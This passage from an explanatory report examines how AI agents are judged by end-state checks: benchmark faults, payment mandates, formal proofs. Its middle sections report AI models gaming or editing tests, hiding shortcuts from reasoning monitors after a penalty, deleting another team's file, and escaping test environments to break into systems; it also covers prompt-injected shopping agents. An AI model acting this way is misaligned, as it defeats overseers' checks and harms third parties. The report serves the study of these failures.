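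By this measure, the minimum of 324.95 AAVE was sound, because it would have accepted any good trade, but it was very incomplete. A minimum of 458,000 AAVE would have had the opposite fault, because it would have rejected a trade that cost the user 0.5% in fees and price impact, which most people would have accepted.

Nobody can list every state in R for a real task, so researchers estimate both properties from samples. The estimate of completeness depends heavily on which wrong results the sample includes. If the sample had left out the reordered list, the second condition would have scored as well as the fourth.

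### Can language models write the conditions?

Outside trading, most people will state what they want in ordinary language, and a language model could translate it into conditions a program can check, such as a postcondition like Hoare's. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls this translation user-intent formalisation.

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues measured how well language models turn a description of a function into an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition on the output is false. They named this task nl2postcond. They ran each assertion on a correct version of the function to see whether it wrongly stopped the program, then on faulty versions produced by other language models to count how many it caught.

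The generated assertions were generally correct and could tell many faulty programs from correct ones. The researchers also used Defects4J, a collection of several hundred bugs from real Java projects that includes the code before and after each repair. The assertions caught 64 of these bugs, which is useful for checks written from comments alone, but they missed most of the others.

Running code cannot test every specification, because a condition such as "no smaller number has this property" may cover infinitely many numbers. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, studied specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. For each example of an input and its correct output, the tool tries to prove that the specification allows that output and forbids an altered one. For the list above, the specification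 would have to allow 1, 3, 4 and forbid, say, 1, 3, 5.

Lahiri compared the resulting scores with people's judgements of Dafny specifications for short programming problems. The two agreed closely, but the method also found cases that people had labelled incorrectly. This suggests that having an expert read the specification isn't enough, even for short programs.

Newer systems write the constraints while carrying out a task. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives a task and a plan in ordinary language. Before the agent starts, a model splits the requirements into "atomic" constraints, which cannot be divided further. After each step, the agent checks the relevant constraints and tries again if any fail. On tests of planning and science problems, it did better than both the language models alone and an earlier planning method.

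The agent also has a command that repeats a step for every item in a list, because Srivastava and colleagues noticed that models often handle only some of the items. A model that skips items when doing the work could make a similar mistake when checking it. If language models write the constraints, carry out the steps and judge the results, one misreading of the request can get through all three stages. After a set number of failed attempts, RunAgent accepts an ordinary model response to finish the plan. CoW's settlement contract cancels the trade instead.

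### Proving the wrong theorem

This problem is easy to see in mathematics because the checker can be almost perfect. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a program verifies every step. But the program verifies a proof of the formal statement, which someone has to translate from the original problem.

Small details of the language can change the meaning. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This makes the ordinary arithmetic rule "if a − b = 0, then a = b" false, and it makes it easy to prove that "a − b is never negative", which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A translator can also accidentally add assumptions that contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable.

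In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined a widely used set of competition problems, each stated in both ordinary language and formal terms. They found discrepancies between the two statements in more than half of the problems. To measure the effect, they had models read the ordinary problem, translate it into a formal statement and prove the result, and gave credit only if the proof matched the original question.

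Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If failures at the two stages were independent, about 67% of problems should have passed both, but the best combination solved only about 36%. After the researchers corrected the statements, the best result rose to 70%. So a large part of the shortfall came from errors in the benchmark's statements, which people had used to measure progress for years.

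An unsolved problem can have the same fault. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124, which concerns writing large whole numbers as sums of powers. The proof was correct, but mathematicians then pointed out that an earlier version of the problem was harder because it did not count 1 as a power. The formal statement followed a looser wording, so the proof solved an easier version of the problem and left the harder one open.

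In all these cases, an easier statement is more likely to be proved. A system that tries many translations and keeps those it can prove will therefore tend to keep mistranslations that make the problem easier.

### Asking questions and showing examples

The most direct remedy is to ask the user what they meant. For the list, one question is enough: "Should I keep one copy of each repeated number, or remove them all?" But the software has to notice that the request is ambiguous, and the user has to understand the options. A question such as "Is a minimum of 324.95 AAVE acceptable?" helps only someone who knows what AAVE is worth.

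Examples are often easier to judge than conditions. TiCoder, described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024), has a model write several candidate programs and some tests, then shows the user a test on which the programs disagree. If the user confirms that the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4, TiCoder discards the programs that return anything else. If each answer eliminates half of the candidates, three answers narrow eight to one. The approved tests also remain as a partial specification for later changes.

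In a study with 15 programmers, those using this method were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. The researchers also tested it on two sets of Python problems with four language models. Within five answers, the share of problems whose first suggested program was correct rose by an average of 46 percentage points. An idealised substitute for a user gave these answers, so the tests measured the benefit of correct answers but not how often people would give them.

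Aave's warning was also a kind of example, since it described the result of one trade and asked for approval. But TiCoder's users see a small input and output they can check for themselves. A dollar figure would have made the swap easier to check. A second quote for 1% of the deposit would have been even more revealing, because it would have offered nearly as much AAVE.

### Learning from corrections

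People often recognise a bad result without being able to state the rule it breaks. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified the work of coding agents. In 135 of them (41%), the person pointed out a problem but did not say what the result should be.

The LiveAsset system infers the missing requirement by comparing the agent's work before and after the correction. For example, an agent drafts a review of a hair styler, and the user objects to a claim about how much time it saves because they had never timed it. LiveAsset records that fact, a requirement to use a placeholder when the real figure is unknown, and an explanation of why personal claims should reflect experience. When a later draft claims a saving of 10 minutes, a checker prompts the agent to replace the number.

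Each learned requirement j has two parts, a test αⱼ of whether it applies and a test βⱼ of whether the agent has met it. For a request q and the agent's actions and results y, the goal is:

if αⱼ(q, y) = 1, then βⱼ(q, y) = 1.

The first test matters because a preference that is right in one setting can be wrong in another. Someone who rejects invented figures in a product review may want them in a short story. Liu and colleagues found that LiveAsset met learned requirements more often than systems based on stored memories, skills or fixed rules. They tested it on five benchmarks, with simulated users supplying the corrections.

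This method learns only after a mistake, so it is suitable for drafts and routine bookings but not for a first trade of $50 million. LiveAsset also runs its check after the agent's tools have acted and before the user sees the reply, so it can have the agent rewrite a sentence but can't undo a payment.

### Default limits

Software can apply a default limit without knowing what the user meant. Aave responded to the swap with Aave Shield, which blocks any trade with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns Shield off in the settings. It would have stopped the trade that went through and the rejected quotes of $5 million to $6 million. The idea wasn't new. According to Rekt, the trading site LlamaSwap refused to make the same trade. Rekt also reports that Marc Zeller, whose company worked for Aave's token holders, claimed Aave's previous interface had a limit of about 30%, which disappeared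 when Aave switched to CoW.

CoW had argued that blocking trades takes away a choice people sometimes need. If a token is collapsing, its owner may prefer a 40% loss to waiting and losing everything. Aave Shield keeps that choice but moves it from a box beside the trade to a separate settings page, so a user is less likely to accept the risk out of habit.

A single percentage limit also treats very different losses alike. A 25% impact costs $25 on a $100 trade, and would have cost $12.6 million on this one. By Coin Metrics' valuation, the Uniswap part of the trade lost about 24%, so the shield would have allowed that part on its own. A second limit in dollars would catch such losses, but someone would have to choose that number too.

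## What do AI agents do when they are judged by end states?

Developers now test AI agents much as CoW settles trades. They give an agent a task and a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of software where mistakes do no harm. When the agent signals that it has finished, a program checks the result, such as a database, files or the output of the agent's code, and marks it as a pass or a fail. Developers use these marks to compare agents, and they also train agents by rewarding the attempts that pass.

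No user's money is at stake, so researchers can run a task as often as they like. They can count how often the check is wrong and how often agents exploit its errors.

### Checking a shop's database

*τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, introduced one of the best-known tests. It has 165 customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database.

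In this invented example, a customer wants to exchange a medium blue T-shirt for a large one and have the $4 price difference refunded to a gift card. The check has four steps:

1. The benchmark loads a fresh copy of the database, in state s.
2. The agent talks to the customer and uses its tools, which leaves the database in state s′.
3. The benchmark loads another fresh copy and runs the tool calls that its builders recorded as the correct solution. This produces a target state, s*.
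4. The agent passes if s′ is equivalent to s*.

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Exchanges the shirt and refunds $4 to the gift card | Pass |
| Does the same, after looking up the wrong order twice | Pass |
| Refunds the $4 to a credit card | Fail |
| Makes the exchange correctly, but also changes the customer's saved address | Fail |
| Makes the exchange correctly, but falsely promises delivery tomorrow | Pass |
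| Offers a large green shirt, which the customer happily accepts | Fail |

The changed address is a side effect that nobody had to forbid in advance. Unlike Dana with her travel agent, the shop can tell the AI agent to "change nothing else", because the shop's database has a limited number of entries and the target state specifies all of them.

The false promise passes because it isn't in the database. The green shirt fails because the builders recorded only one acceptable result. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a single check on the end state misses the quality of the conversation and the efficiency of the work. τ-bench can also check the agent's messages and actions, but for most tasks the main score omits these checks. ToolSandbox, another test that *When Interfaces Speak* describes, also sets conditions on the steps by checking for milestones and forbidden events during the task.

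Yao and colleagues also measured consistency by counting how often an agent passes a task in every one of several attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed fewer than half of the tasks. On the shop tasks, it passed all eight of eight attempts less than 25% of the time.

### An agent that does nothing

Some of the airline's customers ask for things the policy doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that did nothing but return empty replies. It passed 38% of the 50 airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the 115 shop tasks, for a total of about 26 of the 165 tasks. It would do equally well on the consistency test, since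 it does the same thing every time.

A few other tasks looked for particular text in the agent's reply. An agent that printed the entire database would pass those too.

Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had faults in the check and seven in the tasks. The table also includes results from earlier studies they cite.

| Benchmark | Fault in the check | Effect |
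|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Tests miss some cases | Wrong repairs can pass on 5.2% of tasks |
| SWE-bench Lite | Tests miss some cases | Wrong repairs can pass on 7.7% of tasks |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacking websites) | Looks for a command in a log, not for proof that it ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
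| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a browser) | Relies on websites that have since changed | Scores 28 points too low for one agent |

People had reviewed the tests in SWE-bench Verified by hand, so its 5.2% is probably better than most test suites would show. Even 5.2% is enough to affect rankings when the leading agents are only a few points apart. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were incorrect.

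Most of these checks are incomplete, because they accept results the user wouldn't want. OSWorld's check is unsound, because it rejects correct work. For checks on an end state, Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every state that a successful agent could reach, inspecting what should stay the same as well as what should change, and choosing targets that an agent can't reach trivially. The first recommendation is hard to follow because a task's builders have to anticipate every such state, such as the green shirt in the T-shirt task.

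### Tests that contradict the task

A faulty check does more damage when agents exploit it instead of doing the work honestly. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some models often did this. On its research-engineering tasks, OpenAI's o3 in particular exploited details of the scoring to raise its scores. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, describes a task where this happened a lot. The agent had to make a training script run faster while keeping the resulting model almost the same.

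Counting such cases usually requires someone to read each solution and decide whether it was a clever answer or a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might require the function to classify 7 as not prime. An honest solution fails that test, so any solution that passes must have departed from the description.

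The researchers made two kinds of impossible task. In the "one-off" kind, a single test has a wrong expected value. In the "conflicting" kind, the original test stays and a second one demands a different answer for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either version passed.

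The instructions told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

The set-up made a large difference, as GPT-5's pass rates on the conflicting tasks show:

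| Set-up | Short problems | Repairs in larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| Loose instructions | 92% | 66% |
| Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | 1% | 54% |
| Strict instructions, with a way to hand the task to a person | – | 9% |
| Tests hidden from the agent | – | Near zero |

The 92% is hard to interpret because the loosest instructions asked the agent to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that satisfied the tests may have just guessed wrong about which mattered more. The 54% can't be explained this way, because those instructions explicitly told the agent not to shape its code around faulty tests.

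Giving agents an honest alternative to gaming the tests worked well for OpenAI's models, cutting o3's gaming rate from 49% to 12%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced gaming in every model but also made them worse at the original, possible tasks. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate across all models on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average gaming rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

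### Rates in newer models

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in the model's system card, the safety document that developers publish with a new model, in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives the share of impossible tasks on which each model gamed the check:

| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
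| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Warning against gaming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen | Warning against gaming | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better in every row and responded more to the warning. Opus 4.6 gamed the screen tasks more often with the warning than without it.

Outside testing has since found large differences between developers. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates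 of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

The 4.1% doesn't show a fall from Mythos Preview's 37.5%, because most of Gray Swan's scenarios presumably have an honest solution, while the impossible tasks have none. The tracker also counts a wider range of behaviour. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The deletion did free the space, and nothing in the request covered other people's files.

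*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules in cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and the violations included searching the internet for the solution. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI used another language model to spot the violations and may have missed some, so the true rates of rule-breaking could be higher.

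One of AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible, and the model persisted to the point of trying to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want* discusses a more serious incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking a cybersecurity test left the test environment and, as InternetUA reports, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers.

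More capable models generally gamed checks more in Zhong and colleagues' tests, but AISI found no clear trend, and some of the strongest models available have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a lot, as well as capability. These differences make scores hard to compare between developers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that a test that counts loopholes as success effectively penalises models that solve the task as intended.

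### Why a fixed check teaches gaming

Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, and a program checks whether each result passes, but not why. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed.

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 40% of its attempts. In 1% of attempts it instead exploits an error in the check, which always works. In a simple form of this training, the developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model to reproduce them in the same proportions. If x is the share of attempts that exploit the error, h is the success rate of honest attempts, and x′ is the new share after one round, then:

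x′ / (1 − x′) = (1/h) × x / (1 − x).

With h at 0.4, each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by 2.5:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that exploit the error | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 0.4% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think training was going very well. The exploit takes over faster on hard tasks. It becomes the majority after 44 rounds if honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, but after two rounds if they succeed 5% of the time.

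The example assumes that the model doesn't get better at the real task. In practice it does, which raises h and slows the exploit's spread. An exploit can't spread if the model never tries it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common and tests it on real training runs.

Developers can reduce the problem by writing better tests. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes one way to build them for training coding agents. An AI agent lists what the task description requires, runs a correct program on suitable inputs, and records the results as tests. It then removes any demand that the description doesn't support. If the description requires the program to report a certain type of error, the test can require that type but not a particular wording. This review mainly stops the tests from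 rejecting correct work. The tests then stay fixed, so any error left in them will earn the model a reward every time the model finds it.

A model that learns to game one faulty check can also become more likely to game others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on examples of gaming that did only minor harm. The model's rate of successful gaming on tasks where this did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit transfer. *Why do models task game* found a looser link. Models that game agentic tasks more often also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a program that doesn't exist.

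CoW's solvers likewise exploited differences between what the score rewarded and what it was meant to reward when they overbid to collect rewards or skipped users' hooks. But they knew what they were doing and why, so overbidding stopped being worthwhile when CoW changed its rewards. A trained model may keep gaming checks after its developer has fixed the one it learned to game, even in jobs that offer no rewards. Solvers also have a bond to lose and cannot alter the settlement contract, whereas coding agents are often allowed to edit their own tests.

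### A penalty on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes includes plans to game the check. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes one model that wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Penalising such plans during training may not be sensible. Google saw the effects when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

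Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the result in October. It comes from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
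| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the features in the second row reliably indicate the number of shortcuts, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

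In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence comes from only two runs. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Even without such a penalty, written reasoning is an incomplete record. AISI found that models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

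### A checker that ignores the agent's account

An agent's report on its own work is no more reliable than its reasoning, so some newer checkers don't read it. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does office work on a computer and must pass a "finish gate" before it can stop. The gate is a separate copy of the language model. It receives the user's request and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or plan, and it can't edit anything. It has to find the finished work itself, and it disregards evidence that exists only in extra files the agent created. If it rejects the work, it identifies the problem and sends the agent back, up to three times.

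The gate checks stored data because a screenshot can hide mistakes. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 could contain a formula or just a typed number, which won't update when other cells change. In one run, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloads folder held a file with all 14, but the gate checked the calendar's own data and found only eight.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 108 long tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. The agent submitted 105 of them to the gate:

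| Gate's final decision | Work was correct | Work was not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The gate rejected nine of the 105 submissions, and eight of those rejections were justified, so a rejection was a reliable sign of a fault. Acceptance was almost no evidence that a submission was correct, since 29% of the 96 accepted submissions were correct, compared with 28% of all submissions.

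The gate was good at detecting files that were missing, unsaved or in the wrong place. Most of the work it wrongly accepted had the right form but contained wrong values or other reasoning errors. To catch a wrong figure, the gate has to work out the right one from the same documents, and it tends to misread them in the same way the agent did. Withholding the agent's account of its work prevents the agent from persuading the gate to accept it, but doesn't make the gate better at working out the right answer.

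The agent still completed more tasks with the gate (26.9%) than without it (23.1%), a difference of about four tasks out of 108, though some of that difference could be chance. The gate sent 28 tasks back for correction at least once, and the agent went on to complete six of them.

Another approach is to require an attempt to pass two different checks. *StatePortal* (2026) introduces 61 tasks in games and other software, where an attempt passes only if the program's internal data and a screenshot both look right. If each check wrongly accepted 10% of bad results, and their errors were independent, only 1% of bad results would pass both. But if each also wrongly rejected 5% of good results, the pair would reject almost 10% of good results.

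Checking the end state also doesn't explain why an agent failed. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) checks conditions after every step instead. For example, if an agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirts are available, the system recounts the shirts in the tool's response. A language model then uses the list of violations to find the step from which the agent never recovered. The model can overrule a violation if the context justifies the action, because the conditions are machine-written and some will be wrong.

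To build a test for this system, Barke and colleagues had people read failed runs, which took about 20 minutes for each τ-bench run. GPT-4o failed 39 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks. The most common cause, in 13 of the 39, was that the agent lacked some of the information it needed about what the customer wanted.

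## Where do outcome constraints already bind AI agents?

AI agents also work under outcome constraints outside tests, when they make purchases, prove theorems, write programs or make business decisions. These uses differ mainly in who writes the constraint and how much the check misses.

| Area | Who writes the constraint | Who checks it | What it bounds | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | An AI agent drafts it and the user signs | The merchant and the payment companies | Items, price, seller and time | Delivery, returns, cheaper offers |
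| Mathematics | Whoever translates the claim into formal language | A small program | The truth of the formal statement | Whether it matches the original claim |
| Verified code | A programmer, sometimes with AI | A proof tool | Results for all permitted inputs | Anything outside the specification |
| Business decisions | Managers and engineers | Code, AI graders and access controls | Results and conduct | Errors that the graders miss |

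### One purchase, field by field

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let merchants and payment companies confirm what a user has authorised an AI agent to buy. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the final basket, while a user who wants the agent to buy on its own signs a "mandate" listing the conditions any purchase must meet. This mandate is very close to an intent in DeFi.

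AP2's worked example is a purchase of limited-edition sneakers. The mandate has one half for the merchant, about what to buy, and another for the payment companies, about how to pay:

| Field | Value | Who checks it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The ID of the gold sneaker, women's size 9 | Merchant | Condition on the result |
| Quantity | 1 | Merchant | Condition on the result |
| Allowed merchant | Demo Merchant | Merchant | Condition on the result |
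| Amount | $0 to $200 | Credential provider | Condition on the result |
| Allowed payee | Demo Merchant | Credential provider | Condition on the result |
| Reference | A code that ties the payment half to the purchase half | Payment processor | Permission |
| Agent's key | The only key that can complete the mandate | All of them | Permission |
| Expiry | One hour after creation | All of them | Permission |

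The credential provider is the service that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet. The purchase then goes like this:

1. The agent drafts both halves. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the user, who approves them with, say, a fingerprint.
2. The agent fills a basket. The merchant signs a checkout for one pair at $199, with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
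3. The agent signs a final version of each half and attaches the user's signed original.
4. The credential provider compares the $199 and the payee with the user's conditions, then releases a payment token for this purchase only.
5. The merchant compares the basket with the user's conditions, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.

At $205, the purchase would fail at step 4. A checker must also fail any condition it doesn't recognise, and it can then request that the user come back and approve the basket in person.

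The item check is stricter than it looks. Write rᵢ for the quantity the user wants under requirement i, qⱼ for the number of item j in the basket, and xᵢⱼ for how many of item j count towards requirement i. The basket passes if whole numbers xᵢⱼ exist, zero wherever item j isn't acceptable for requirement i, with:

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = rᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every j.

The first equation means that the basket contains everything the user asked for. The second means that it contains nothing else, so the agent can't add extras such as socks. Suppose the user wants one item in red or blue and another that must be red, and the basket holds one red item and one blue. A program might match the red item to the first requirement, leaving nothing that meets the second. AP2's documentation suggests a standard network-flow algorithm, which would find the right assignment.

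### What a hijacked shopping agent could do

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text in a web page or message takes control of the agent reading it. They therefore treat every AI agent as a potential attacker and rely on the constraints to limit the damage it can do. In the sneaker example, a hijacked agent can't send $200 to a stranger, because the payee has to be Demo Merchant.

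But the agent also drafts the constraint. If it has misunderstood the user or is under someone else's control, the user's only protection is to read the screen carefully, a safeguard that failed in the $50 million AAVE trade. A mandate that accepts fifty products instead of a single product also lets a hijacked agent pick the worst of them at the highest permitted price. AP2 has no auction between agents to push the price below the limit.

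Reusing a mandate is another risk. The rules forbid an agent to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but an attacker who controls the agent may be able to ignore this rule. The specification allows payment companies to refuse repeats but doesn't require them to. If two $199 checkouts went through, each would meet the conditions and the user would pay $398. CoW's settlement contract avoids this by keeping a single record of how much of each order solvers have filled.

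All of these checks also happen before the shoes arrive. The merchant's signed checkout is a promise, so the check is closer to the cross-chain form C(s, m), where m is a message about something the checker can't see. AP2 defines no condition for shipping or returns, so the merchant could change "30-day returns" to "no returns" and the purchase would still pass. The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves dispute handling to others.

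### Mastercard's version

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a similar chain of three signatures. The card provider vouches for the user's device for about a year. The user's device signs conditions for the agent, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs a specific purchase, with a signature that lasts about five minutes. An example request is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse".

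Software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, while descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational. A user who asks for a blue racket could therefore get a red one unless the conditions identify a particular product. In AP2's example, the shoe size is enforceable because the merchant gives each size its own ID.

A draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, points out that such mandates describe the transaction but not the circumstances around it. It proposes further conditions, such as a trading venue being open or an account having enough money at the moment of purchase.

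### Conditions and permissions

The last column of the sneaker table uses a distinction from Xia and colleagues' formal model. A constraint tests only the resulting state, while a permission takes an agent, a proposed transaction and the current state, and returns "allow" or "deny". Spending limits and expiry times are permissions because the answer depends on who is acting and when.

Some of AP2's optional fields combine the two. A mandate can allow a purchase every month for up to twelve months, within a total budget of $1,000. If the agent has already spent $940, a $70 purchase must fail even if the same purchase would have passed a month earlier. To check this, the payment company has to keep a running total, much like the record of past events that planning researchers add to a state.

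### How far payment mandates have spread

AP2's first version had separate mandates for the user's intent and the final basket. Version 0.2 replaces these with open and closed stages of one checkout mandate. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, where two working groups are continuing the work. Verifiable Intent was still a draft (version 0.1) in spring 2026.

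Other organisations are working on overlapping standards. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed "Intent Services" that would let payment companies register and look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A shared register might also help detect attempts to use a mandate twice. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the three companies started a joint project in September to identify trustworthy agents. Identifying the agent that placed an order doesn't show that the order is what the user wanted. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win.

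*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's agent Muse within 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that purchases averaged over $200. These figures don't show how many purchases used a signed mandate. Neither AP2's nor Mastercard's specification measures how often its checks stop a bad purchase or block a good one. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

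### AI agents that trade through intents

An AI agent can also act on either side of a DeFi intent, by turning a user's request into an order or by acting as a solver and looking for a route. The settlement contract would need no changes, because it checks signatures and balances regardless of who or what produced them. For the same reason, the trading volumes given earlier don't show how much of the trading involves AI.

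If an AI solver picks a bad route, it loses the auction or the transaction fails, and the user's minimum holds either way. But an AI agent that signs orders for a user chooses the minimum itself, so the contract no longer protects the user from the agent's mistakes. Suppose a user lets an agent sell up to 2 ETH in the next 24 hours. If the agent signs an order to sell the 2 ETH for at least 1 USDC, the contract will enforce only that minimum. The permission caps the loss at 2 ETH, or about $4,850 at the price used earlier. To limit the loss further, the user's account would need a rule the agent can't change, such as a minimum based on an outside price feed.

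The standards for this are new, and Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum proposals aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status. They also cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024, but that figure measures what investors paid for tokens, not how well the agents trade.

### Proofs that a small program can check

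OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, 2026. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. A version of the proof in Lean followed the next day, and OpenAI published both versions on October 26.

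The formal statement is the outcome constraint here, and the AI is the solver. The checker is Lean's kernel, the fairly small program that verifies each step. A much simpler claim shows how this works: n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. Testing a million values would leave infinitely many unchecked. A proof needs only two parts:

- For n = 0, the value is 0, which is even.
- Moving from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1), because (n + 1)² + (n + 1) = (n² + n) + 2(n + 1). Adding an even number to an even number gives an even number.

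In Lean, every statement is a type, a description that an object may or may not fit, and a proof is an object that fits it. Lean's kernel checks a submitted proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement. People and AI systems can write proofs using large software that is full of bugs, because the kernel checks whatever the software produces. Independent kernels also exist, so a doubtful reader can check the proof with a second one.

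Mathematics is the strongest case for outcome constraints. Rechecking a finished proof usually takes far less computing than finding it, and no expert has to follow the argument. Barring a bug in the proof checker's kernel, the check is also complete in the earlier sense, since it rejects every proof that has a gap. The truth of a theorem doesn't come in degrees, whereas a trade above the minimum can still be better or worse.

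The kernel's check also doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof. The model may have guessed, copied an idea or reasoned wrongly for a week before finding something that worked. Dana's travel agent needs supervision while it works because it can annoy clients and spend rent money, but a proof is only text, and checking it affects nothing else. The AI could still do harm while searching for the proof if it had access to other systems.

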